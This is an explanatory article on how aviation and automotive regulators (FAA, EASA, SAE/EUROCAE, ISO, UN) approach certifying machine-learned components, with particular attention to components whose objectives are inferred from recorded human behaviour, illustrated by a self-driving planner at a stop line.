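# Certifying machine-learned components whose objectives are inferred from people

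## What is certification, and what is an inferred objective?

For aircraft and road vehicles, certification is either an authority's finding that a product meets the applicable safety rules or a manufacturer's legally binding declaration that it does. Certification depends on requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do, precise enough to check the system against. Engineers now train some parts of these systems on data. For some of those parts, nobody has fully written down what the part should pursue, so developers have estimated its aim from what people did, chose, rated or corrected. This estimated aim is called an inferred objective. Driving software trained on recordings of human drivers is a typical example of a part with such an objective.

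### From hazards to requirements

The method is most explicit for large aeroplanes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one accepted approach. The applicant lists the failure conditions, which are the states that failures and errors could put the aircraft in, and sorts them by the severity of their effects. Conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

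| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour, as an order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
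| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Designers have to assume that any one part will fail on any one flight, however reliable it has been.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target of one in a billion per flight hour comes from dividing an overall goal among possible failures. The goal is less than one accident per ten million flight hours for all the aircraft's systems together, and a typical large aircraft is assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. The hundred is plainly a round number, so the target is only approximate.

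A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test programme can demonstrate the figure directly. Applicants calculate it from the failure rates of parts and the redundancy between them. If two independent channels each fail about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is about one in ten billion. The FAA treats such calculations as an aid to engineering judgement and generally does not regard them as enough on their own.

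This arithmetic suits parts that wear out or break. It is little help with design mistakes, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistake and will make it at the same time. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, after which a part no longer functions as intended, from an error, which can be a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple system, but it is impossible or impractical in a complex one, where applicants can instead use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors.

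The amount of work certification requires depends on the harm a malfunction could cause. Aviation expresses this as an assurance level, from A (catastrophic) down to E (no safety effect). The standard DO-178C gives the details for airborne software. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway set out to reconstruct the argument that the standard leaves unstated. He counted 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at level B and none at level E. In his first sorting of the 71, he expected 21 to bear on whether the software is correct and 36 on how much confidence to have in its correctness, with the other 14 as context. So a level A component comes with good evidence of how hard people looked for mistakes, but no measured rate of the mistakes they missed.

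Much of this work consists of validation, which checks whether the requirements are complete and correct, and verification, which checks whether the product meets them. People outside the field often confuse the two. Suppose a parking brake is required to hold a car on a slope of 20 per cent. An engineer verifies the brake by parking the car on such a slope. Validating the requirement involves finding out whether owners live on steeper hills, which no test of the brake can show. The FAA expects both validation and verification, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the industry's recommended practice, covers both.

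Traceability is the documented link from each part of a design back to the requirement it serves. In its software engineering guidance, NASA recommends links that engineers can follow in both directions. Engineers can then find functions that nobody built by tracing from the requirements to the code, and "orphan" elements that no requirement called for by tracing back from the code. The project team has to discuss why any orphans are there.

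Holloway found that DO-178C implicitly assumes that correct software is safe software. He did not think this true in general, but it holds if a separate safety process has given the software team adequate requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, the final report of the same project, listed this "foundational reliance" on system requirements among their main observations. A team could meet every objective at level A and still deliver a program that correctly implements a bad requirement. Engineers manage this known risk in conventional software by reviewing the requirement, but there may be no requirement to review when the objective is inferred.

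### Who approves, under what conditions, and on what argument

For an aircraft, the authority decides whether the design complies. American car makers self-certify, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles. As NHTSA (2016) explained in advice to importers, federal law makes the manufacturer responsible for certifying that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards. Equipment that no standard covers needs no certification, but if the agency or the maker finds a safety defect in it, the maker must notify owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA has also run a programme of compliance tests since 1968. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle or system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) lays down the procedure for the automated driving systems of fully automated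 vehicles.

The difference between type approval and self-certification matters for learned components because it determines who must be convinced that the evidence is good enough. Type approval requires the developer to convince an outsider before the product is in use, while self-certification lets the developer make that judgement and answer for it afterwards. Under either arrangement, if the requirement that the evidence should be judged against is missing, it has to come from somewhere else.

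Every such judgement is also limited to stated conditions, which for learned components are usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. A concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a component is designed to function as intended. Developers describe those conditions as parameters, each with a range and a distribution. For a driving system, the parameters might include road type, speed, rainfall and light. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft United Nations rules on automated driving, reports that the rules put a similar emphasis on operating conditions.

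The usefulness of an operational design domain (ODD) depends on its list of parameters. EASA uses the term "novelty" for an input that fits every declared parameter but that the developers would have excluded if they had thought to declare one more. For example, a driving system whose ODD covers rain, light and speed, but not temporary road markings, will encounter novelties at roadworks. An ODD also defines only the conditions in which a component should work, not the objective it should pursue in them.

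Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case when no fixed test can settle whether a system is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It contains conclusions, evidence, reasoning that connects the two, the context in which the conclusions apply, and assumptions. The common definition also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon sensibly left those words out, because people also write bad safety cases and need a name for them.

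The safety case is now central to road regulation. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal commentary from the month before, explains that manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case.

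### Four sources of a component's aim

How much of this machinery still works for a learned component depends on where the component's aim came from.

The easiest source to handle is a set of labels for a defined task. In supervised learning, as EASA describes it, a cost function measures the gap between the model's output and the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to shrink that gap. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network of this kind to find four points on a runway, such as its corners, in a picture taken on approach. Other software can then work out the camera's position from those points. Engineers can write down the task, the form of the answer and the accuracy they need. The accuracy requirement is demanding, because an error of more than two pixels can put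 the estimated position out by hundreds of metres. (The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4.) Nobody writes down how to recognise a runway; the network learned that from examples, and an assessor cannot trace it to a line of design. But each picture has a right answer that anyone can compare with the output.

Some human judgement enters even here, through the labels. About 64 per cent of the images came from airports with parallel runways, where two or three can appear in one picture. The picture alone doesn't show which one the aircraft is supposed to land on, so Valentin and colleagues had to add that information by painting a small coloured square in the corner, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. They describe the square as carrying the pilot's intent. The labels had reflected a choice of runway that the written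 task left out, and the team noticed because the task was impossible without it. Subtler choices, about which images to collect or what counts as a visible corner, can go unnoticed. EASA now includes the selection and labelling of data among the things developers have to control.

A second source is a reward function that engineers write. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the rule that maps what a system senses to what it does) practises in an environment, usually a simulator, and training favours behaviour that earns a high score. The reward function states the objective in full, including the weights, but does not specify the behaviour that training will produce. Suppose a driving policy loses one point for each second of delay and three points for crossing a stop line without stopping, and a full stop adds four seconds of delay. Stopping then scores minus four and rolling through scores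 minus three, so training will teach the car to roll through. An assessor could read both penalties, find each reasonable and miss the consequence. Still, the mistake is in a document, where a reviewer has some chance of finding it and an engineer can correct it.

Imitation learning trains a component without a written statement of its objective. Developers record people at work, then train a policy to give high probability to the actions those people took. In symbols, training picks the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. Developers have the recordings, the rules for selecting them and the formula for closeness, but no one has written down what the people were trying to achieve, and the formula has no term for it. The finished component may not contain an explicit objective either. An assessor who asks to inspect its objective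 can be given the network weights and the recordings, but neither is a statement that could be right or wrong.

The last source again provides a reward function, but this one is an estimate. In inverse reinforcement learning, developers compute the reward function that would best explain some observed behaviour. In preference learning, people compare two examples of behaviour and say which is better, and developers fit a function that gives the preferred ones higher scores. In both cases, developers then train a policy on the estimated function. Unlike with imitation, an assessor can give the reward function situations and see what it scores highly. But no engineer chose its values, as one would in writing a reward for an engineered system, and if the function is a neural network, it has no readable terms to review. The developers specified only the mathematical form of the function and an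 assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. That may not be enough to recover the aim, since different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Real products can mix these sources, for example by training a policy on recordings and then refining it with a reward. The distinction is still useful because it shows where traceability fails. With labels, a requirement can be traced to a data set but not through the network trained on it. With imitation or a fitted reward, there is often no requirement to trace from.

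Existing methods for learned components mostly address the first of these problems. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether current aerospace standards were compatible with machine learning. EASA has since proposed extending development assurance with "learning assurance", which aims to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component "satisfies the applicable requirements" and copes with data it has not seen. This definition assumes that the requirements already exist, which is reasonable for a runway detector but not for a component that learned its objective from people.

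### A planner at a stop line

The rest of the discussion uses one example, the planner in a self-driving car. The planner receives a description of the surroundings and chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It learned to do this by imitating recorded human driving. The car is approaching a junction with a stop line on a quiet street, and a parked van hides part of the road it has to cross.

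Suppose the training data contain a hundred drivers in much the same position. Seventy stop at the line, and thirty see nobody coming and roll over it at about 10 km/h. What the planner learns depends on a technical choice. If training penalises the squared difference between the planner's speed and the recorded speed, the planner learns the average and crosses the line at about 3 km/h, which none of the drivers did. If it reproduces the spread of human behaviour, it stops seven times in ten. If it takes the most common action, it always stops. The same recordings can therefore produce three different behaviours, and no written requirement specifies which one the car should have.

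An assessor could try to supply one from the traffic code. According to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *UN automated driving regulation*, the UN framework obliges a driving system to comply with traffic rules within its ODD. "The car's speed must reach zero before the line" is a requirement anyone can verify, and it would catch the car that crosses at 3 km/h. But it covers only a small part of what the planner does at this junction. After the stop, the car has to creep forward to see past the van, decide how large a gap in the traffic is large enough, and perhaps deal with a cyclist who hesitates. The developers used human driving as their source because they could not write all of that down.

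Developers could also use the recordings themselves as the standard, setting some aside and measuring how closely the planner matches them. But a perfect match would include the thirty drivers who rolled through, so a good score shows that the planner copies the drivers accurately, without showing whether it should. The competent and careful driver described in the UN rules would presumably have stopped, but someone has to turn that description into speeds and distances before anyone can test a car against it. Another possible standard is what the hundred drivers wanted, which was probably some mixture of getting across, not hitting anyone and not wasting time, in proportions that none of them ever stated. Which of these should an assessor verify the planner against?

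## How do aviation bodies assess machine-learned components?

Aviation bodies assess a machine-learned component by examining the data and training behind it, then measuring the finished model on data it has not seen. They do this because a trained model lacks the evidence they normally rely on, a trail from each part of the code to a requirement. The rules are unfinished. Work in Europe, the United States and the industry's joint standards committee began with models that learn from labelled examples and do jobs of modest risk.

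### Where the existing standards fall short

In April 2021, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, published AIR6988, a joint statement of concerns about machine learning. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later presentation by the two bodies' joint committee, existing standards assume that engineers work from knowledge they can write down, that people design software for others to read and audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, engineers work from data, and training produces a detailed design that people cannot directly understand or trace to those requirements.

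Suppose an aircraft must sound a horn below 500 feet if its landing gear is not down. In ordinary software, one line compares the altitude with 500 and another reads the position of the gear, and a reviewer can trace each line to that requirement. Reviewers cannot trace the numbers inside a network, such as the runway detector that Valentin and colleagues trained, to requirements in this way.

Testing loses some of its force too. Developers of critical software measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run, because code that no test has reached may hide a function nobody asked for. For the gear warning, they need test cases both above and below 500 feet. A neural network sends every input through much the same arithmetic. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can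 therefore reach 100 per cent coverage. (The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as people who have to get such components approved.)

They also list a difficulty with the requirements, because what a learned system is meant to do emerges from its training instead of from "shall" statements. When the objective is inferred, this problem is harder than the unreadable design, but most of what aviation bodies have developed since 2021 deals with the design.

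### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the search for errors from the code to the data and training. The component must meet its requirements and show both generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means that it performs about as well on new data as on its training data, and robustness means that it keeps working properly despite noise or unusual conditions.

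The process is usually drawn as a W. Conventional development is drawn as a V, with engineers working down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. EASA adds a second V for the learning. The team first writes requirements for the learned part and declares its operational design domain (ODD). It then collects data, trains a model, tests it on data kept out of training, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, and returns to the conventional V to test the whole system.

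Each of these steps has objectives. For the data, applicants must define what counts as complete, correct and representative, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and final testing. They must also document the whole process from raw recordings to delivered model, so that if something goes wrong, an investigator can find out exactly which data and which training run produced a given version. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this traceability. It shows how a model was produced, but not why each part of the design is there, which is what tracing to requirements shows in conventional software.

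Developers train networks on powerful computers, and a network may need rounding or compression to run on a smaller onboard computer. The applicant therefore has to show separately that this conversion has not made the network's behaviour worse. The model is then frozen. If the applicant later changes the onboard hardware or the development tools, it must work out which earlier evidence is still valid.

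EASA's most mathematical objective requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation. For example, suppose a component fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs and is given n independent tests. The probability of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a p of about 3/n, so if the component passes every test, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. Ten thousand tests without a failure support a bound of about 3 in 10,000. A bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests, and a bound of 1 in a billion takes about three billion.

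The calculation requires independent tests and test data that resemble what the component will meet in service, and both conditions are hard to meet. Successive frames from one landing approach are nearly identical, so ten thousand frames amount to far fewer than ten thousand independent tests. EASA therefore expects both theoretical analysis and testing on varied, difficult data. It commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find workable methods. According to EASA, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the final report.

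Someone also has to define a failure, and this condition matters more for inferred objectives. For the runway detector, a failure is a point that lands too many pixels from the true corner. For the planner at the stop line, the obvious definition is a departure from the recorded driving, but that would count some rolling over the line as success. The resulting bound would be as mathematically sound as the one for the runway detector, but it may not bound anything people want bounded.

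The ODD partly fills the role that traceability plays in conventional software. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026, EASA accepted that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level. It asks for evidence that the system performs its intended function within its declared operational domain. An assessor who cannot trace part of the network to a requirement can still determine whether an input fell within the declared conditions and whether the test data covered them, but neither check addresses the system's aim.

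EASA does not expect these steps to remove all doubt. It also asks for explanations suited to the reader. Engineers and investigators need to know how the model reaches its outputs, while pilots need to know enough to decide whether to act on an output. Where nobody can fully understand the model's logic, as is common with deep networks, EASA expects extra safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

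### EASA's documents and the AI Act

EASA sorts applications by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system helps a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2 it can decide or act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (There is also a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background without any link to a decision.)

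In March 2024, EASA published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper. EASA states that it is not definitive guidance, but it has practical effect because the agency can refer to it in a certification review item, a document that settles how a particular project will show compliance. By the time of its 2023 roadmap, EASA was already applying the concept papers to projects through special conditions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers and suppliers have submitted applications on this basis.

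The second issue concentrates on supervised learning done before the component enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned parts are below assurance levels A and B. Applicants cannot avoid this limit by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system, because the learned part has to meet the full rigour of the level assigned to it.

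EASA followed with its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a repost of the agency's announcement, gives the proposal's scope as supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in unlabelled data) at Levels 1 and 2. EASA left reinforcement learning, generative AI, knowledge-based systems and hybrids of these to a later extension. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the general framework to particular domains, such as aircraft design or air traffic management.

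On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation, ending on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and extends the guidance to Level 3. The agency expects Level 3 to allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Its announcement does not distinguish a reward function that engineers write from one that they fit to human judgements, which is the distinction that matters for assessing an inferred objective. The proposed rules are still based on Issue 2, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking.

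The legal reason for this rulemaking is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act lists requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These apply to aircraft equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, so that the authorities must take the requirements into account when they make aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act will therefore affect avionics makers mostly through EASA's rules, and what it requires of a learned objective in an aircraft will depend on how EASA writes the requirements into those rules.

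EASA's definition of AI has changed in a way that bears on inferred objectives. Issue 2 used the definition from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which referred to systems that work towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". The newer definition, in use by November 2025, covers technology that generates its outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. A component that learned its objective from recordings fits the newer definition much better. However, the definition only determines what the rules cover, and does not require applicants to work out what an implicit objective is.

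### The industry's draft standard

Aviation authorities often leave technical detail to industry committees, whose standards they then recognise. DO-178C is one such standard for software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019 and has a draft equivalent, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324.

The draft is built around the machine learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, treated as "a single entity for assurance purposes". For a runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and rescales its camera images. Including this code makes sense because a cropping error can ruin the output of a good network. The constituent also lets engineers build on conventional practice. System-level work under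 ARP4754B sets its requirements, the new standard covers data, training and model verification, and DO-178C then applies unchanged to the software that implements the result.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning that developers complete offline, with no further learning in service. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. The first issue stops at assurance level C, the level for major failure conditions. Applicants must still do the usual hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for level A or B.

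Progress has been slow. A first ballot at SAE International closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate gap analysis on reinforcement learning, with a target of 30 June 2027, so the second issue will probably not appear soon.

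According to the committee's presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is a reasonable working rule for a runway detector, because an error in pixels translates into an error in position, and engineers can calculate how large a position error a landing tolerates. It is a poor rule for a component trained to copy people, because high performance then means only that the component copies them closely. The draft has a step that might catch this difference. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a validation process for the constituent's requirements, which includes checking whether the requirements suit its intended purpose. "Validation" has its certification meaning here, whereas in machine learning a "validation set" is the data used for tuning. An assessor who took this step seriously would ask whether "behave like the recorded drivers"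 is a suitable requirement.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA started with applications, whereas EASA started with general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues call these strategies bottom-up and top-down, respectively. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the FAA tells applicants to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate. Where they are, the agency and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on a method for the case at hand.

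The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once deployed, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and the FAA will begin with the fixed kind in low-risk uses. Another of its principles is to avoid treating AI as a person and to keep responsibility with designers and developers. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that certification will involve showing that a system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Read literally, the traceability requirement is hard for any neural network to meet, and harder when the objective is inferred.

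The leading example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because it carries little risk, since it is at level D and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. The company described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results in a white paper. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence could show compliance. The network still had to meet the full rigour of level D.

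Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the project as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. The project does show this for a component like the cruise-level network, which replaces a calculation that engineers already had. Engineers can presumably compare the network's answers with the old algorithm's. Few learned components have such a reference, and a component that learned its objective from people has none.

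The FAA also has a reservation about the draft industry standard, which in its view concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the model that actually flies. In meetings with industry it has proposed six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then measure:

- precision, or how closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data;
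- behaviour, both intended and unintended;
- expected error in use;
- the statistical level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

Testing the finished product makes sense, since a careful process can still produce a bad model. The definitions are less helpful when the aim is inferred. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that intended behaviour is defined as whatever the model outputs for inputs inside its ODD, and unintended behaviour as whatever it outputs for inputs outside it. If the planner at the stop line were judged this way, rolling over the line on an ordinary street would count as intended. The measure of precision would not count this as an error either, provided enough drivers in the modelling data did the same. These definitions work only if the data are right about what the system should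 do. That is a fair assumption for cruise levels, where engineers can compute the answer.

EASA also has reservations about the draft, mainly that it may arrive too late to support the European rules. If the two authorities set different requirements, manufacturers will have to prove compliance twice for the same component. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep some useful systems out of aircraft.

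### Four sources of an aim under these rules

The table shows how the scopes apply to the four sources of a component's aim. "In form" means that the training technique falls within the scope, whether or not the rules provide a way to judge the aim.

| Source of the aim | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 3 | ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for a defined task | Covered at Levels 1 and 2 | Covered, with Level 3 added | Covered up to level C | Case by case, low risk first |
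| Reward function that engineers write | Deferred | Added | Deferred | Case by case |
| Imitation of recorded people | Covered in form | Covered in form | Covered in form up to level C | Case by case |
| Reward function estimated from people | Deferred | Added in form | Deferred | Case by case |

Current guidance best covers tasks with labelled data, and restricts them mainly by capping risk. If a landing depended entirely on the runway detector, a failure could be catastrophic, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of the industry standard would allow that use. Designers can instead use the network to advise the pilot, or add a run-time monitor of the kind that the standard ASTM F3269 describes.

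Imitation is the awkward case. In its basic form it is supervised learning, with situations as inputs and recorded human actions as labels, so it falls within the scope of both the European proposal and the industry draft. Suppose a developer trains a taxiing system on recordings of pilots, some of whom creep past a holding line without stopping. The developer could require the system's speed to stay within 2 km/h of the recorded speed in 95 per cent of test cases. That requirement is precise and verifiable, the recordings could cover the whole ODD, and the generalisation bound could be tight.

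The problem would appear when the developer checks the labels. The label for a creeping aircraft correctly records what the pilot did. The developer might still decide that the label is wrong and delete it, but would then be relying on a rule about holding lines that did not come from the recordings, and might as well write that rule down as a requirement. Learning assurance can usefully bring a developer to this point, and it works well for rules that people can state when asked. It helps much less with the judgements that led the developer to use recordings in the first place, such as how quickly to taxi past a parked aircraft with people around it.

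By contrast, when a reward function is written by hand, the aim is explicit, but most of the rules defer reinforcement learning, the technique that uses it. Researchers are already working on how to assure it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, into an iterative process for reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without collision. An engineer can state both aims and an assessor can test them, which makes the example easier than many real tasks.

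*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, is closer to aviation. Its agent learns in simulation from an explicit reward function with several parts, and engineers then freeze the policy for an operational trial. The agent recommends clearances, and a human controller decides whether to issue them. A second network estimates the agent's future reward from the current situation, which the controller can use as a sign of confidence. But the estimate depends on how the engineers defined the reward. If they gave too little weight to keeping aircraft well apart, for example, the estimate could be high in a situation that an experienced controller would dislike.

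When developers train a policy on an estimated reward function, only the policy normally goes into the aircraft. The reward function stays on the ground as part of the training environment. EASA requires applicants to identify that environment, and to qualify it if they want credit for it, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency prefers to rely on it as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model. This is wise for most learned components, but in this case it directs attention away from the training environment, which is the only place where anyone could inspect the objective.

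A principle in EASA's conference paper could help: if approved organisations rely on an AI-based tool's output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying it, they should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. A fitted reward function is arguably such a tool, since the policy's training depends on its scores and there is often no independent way to check them. To qualify it, though, an assessor would need examples of behaviour for which someone had already decided the right score without using the function.

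## How do automotive bodies assess machine-learned components?

Automotive bodies assess a machine-learned component mainly as part of an argument that the whole vehicle is safe. Manufacturers build that argument using voluntary standards, and in countries with type approval an authority reviews it before the vehicle goes on sale. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a machine learning specification for carmakers in December 2024, while aviation's equivalent is still a draft. The ISO specification is not limited to low-risk functions or supervised learning.

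### Faults, shortcomings and learned parts

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could create and rate each one for severity, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Together the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the most demanding (the reverse of aviation's scale). Sudden full-lock steering at motorway speed gets a D because it could kill, motorway driving is common, and hardly any driver could correct it. If most drivers could correct it, it would get a C. Engineers then write safety goals and requirements. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, the standard encourages developers to trace requirements to tests.

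Many accidents happen without a fault in the system. For example, low sun can blind a working camera. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, whether it comes from a component that performs too poorly or from an incomplete specification.

Suppose the planner from the earlier example rolls over the stop line. Nothing has broken, and the network is behaving as it was trained to, so ISO 21448 would class the error as an incomplete specification. Car safety standards therefore already have a category for an objective that nobody wrote down, but the natural remedy is to complete the specification, which is not possible here.

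ISO's specification for machine learning, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards.

| Document | Source of danger | Example in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault in hardware or software | A memory error corrupts the planned speed |
| ISO 21448 | A design that works as built but not well enough | Low sun hides a cyclist from the camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Either of these, in a part that uses AI | The training data contain few cyclists at dusk, so the network misses them |

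### How PAS 8800 treats a learned part

In PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO accepts that it cannot set detailed requirements for every use of AI in a vehicle, because the uses vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It instead offers principles that each project uses to build its own assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the AI part.

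The team first analyzes the hazards of the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, a step outside the specification. It then derives safety requirements for the AI part using a causal model, which traces bad outputs back to their root causes. For supervised learning, ISO adds steps to refine the definition of the input space, restrict how often harmful outputs occur, and choose metrics and thresholds.

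For a network that detects pedestrians, the vehicle-level requirement might be that the car brakes in time for anyone on a crossing. The team would list the people and conditions the network must handle, such as children, wheelchair users, dusk and rain, and decide which errors matter. Choosing the metric is hard because misses in successive frames may not be independent. If the network missed a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person five frames running about three times in ten million. But if it misses someone in a dark coat once, it will probably miss them again in the next frame. A threshold on the average miss rate could therefore pass a network that hardly ever detects some people.

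The same procedure is harder to apply to the planner. One hazard is that the car pulls out from behind the parked van into the path of another vehicle. The team could require a minimum gap in the traffic, in seconds, but if it takes that number from the recorded drivers, the requirement only repeats what the planner has already learned from them.

Datasets have their own life cycle. The team analyses how flaws in a dataset could lead to harm, writes requirements for the dataset, designs and builds it, then verifies, validates and maintains it. Validation checks whether the dataset suits its purpose. For a planner, the dataset requirements could state how many junctions with hidden traffic the recordings must include and who should be driving in them.

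The assurance argument brings this work together. ISO covers its context, the categories of evidence, and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative argument. An argument for the pedestrian detector might claim that the detector's requirements are adequate, that the data meet the data requirements, and that dangerous misses are rare enough in tests. For the planner, most of the difficulty is in showing that the requirements are adequate. Manufacturers also have to re-evaluate the argument periodically once vehicles are in use, because traffic changes over time and field data may contradict an assumption.

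ISO now lists PAS 8800 as due for revision. It had also considered a separate document of general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned that proposal on 16 March 2026. The proposed document had the same scope as PAS 8800, so the revision may serve the same purpose.

Two further documents help manufacturers argue that the whole vehicle is safe. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises UL 4600, from the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, as covering safety cases, behavioural transparency and system-level assurance for autonomous products. UL 4600 guides developers on what a safety case should address but does not set a pass mark for driving. ISO/TS 5083, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites as a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and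 validation of automated driving systems. One of its annexes applies PAS 8800 to those systems, so a manufacturer can use the safety argument for a learned planner as part of the argument for the whole car.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

The standards are voluntary, but regulators can make a safety case compulsory. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules with largely matching requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, and takes effect in a country only through that country's law.

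Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft that will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, which points to the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January, whereas UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

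The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until after deployment. Sidley reports that the draft called for periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Such an audit can show that a company has a procedure for reviewing training data and follows it, but not that the reviewers made good choices.

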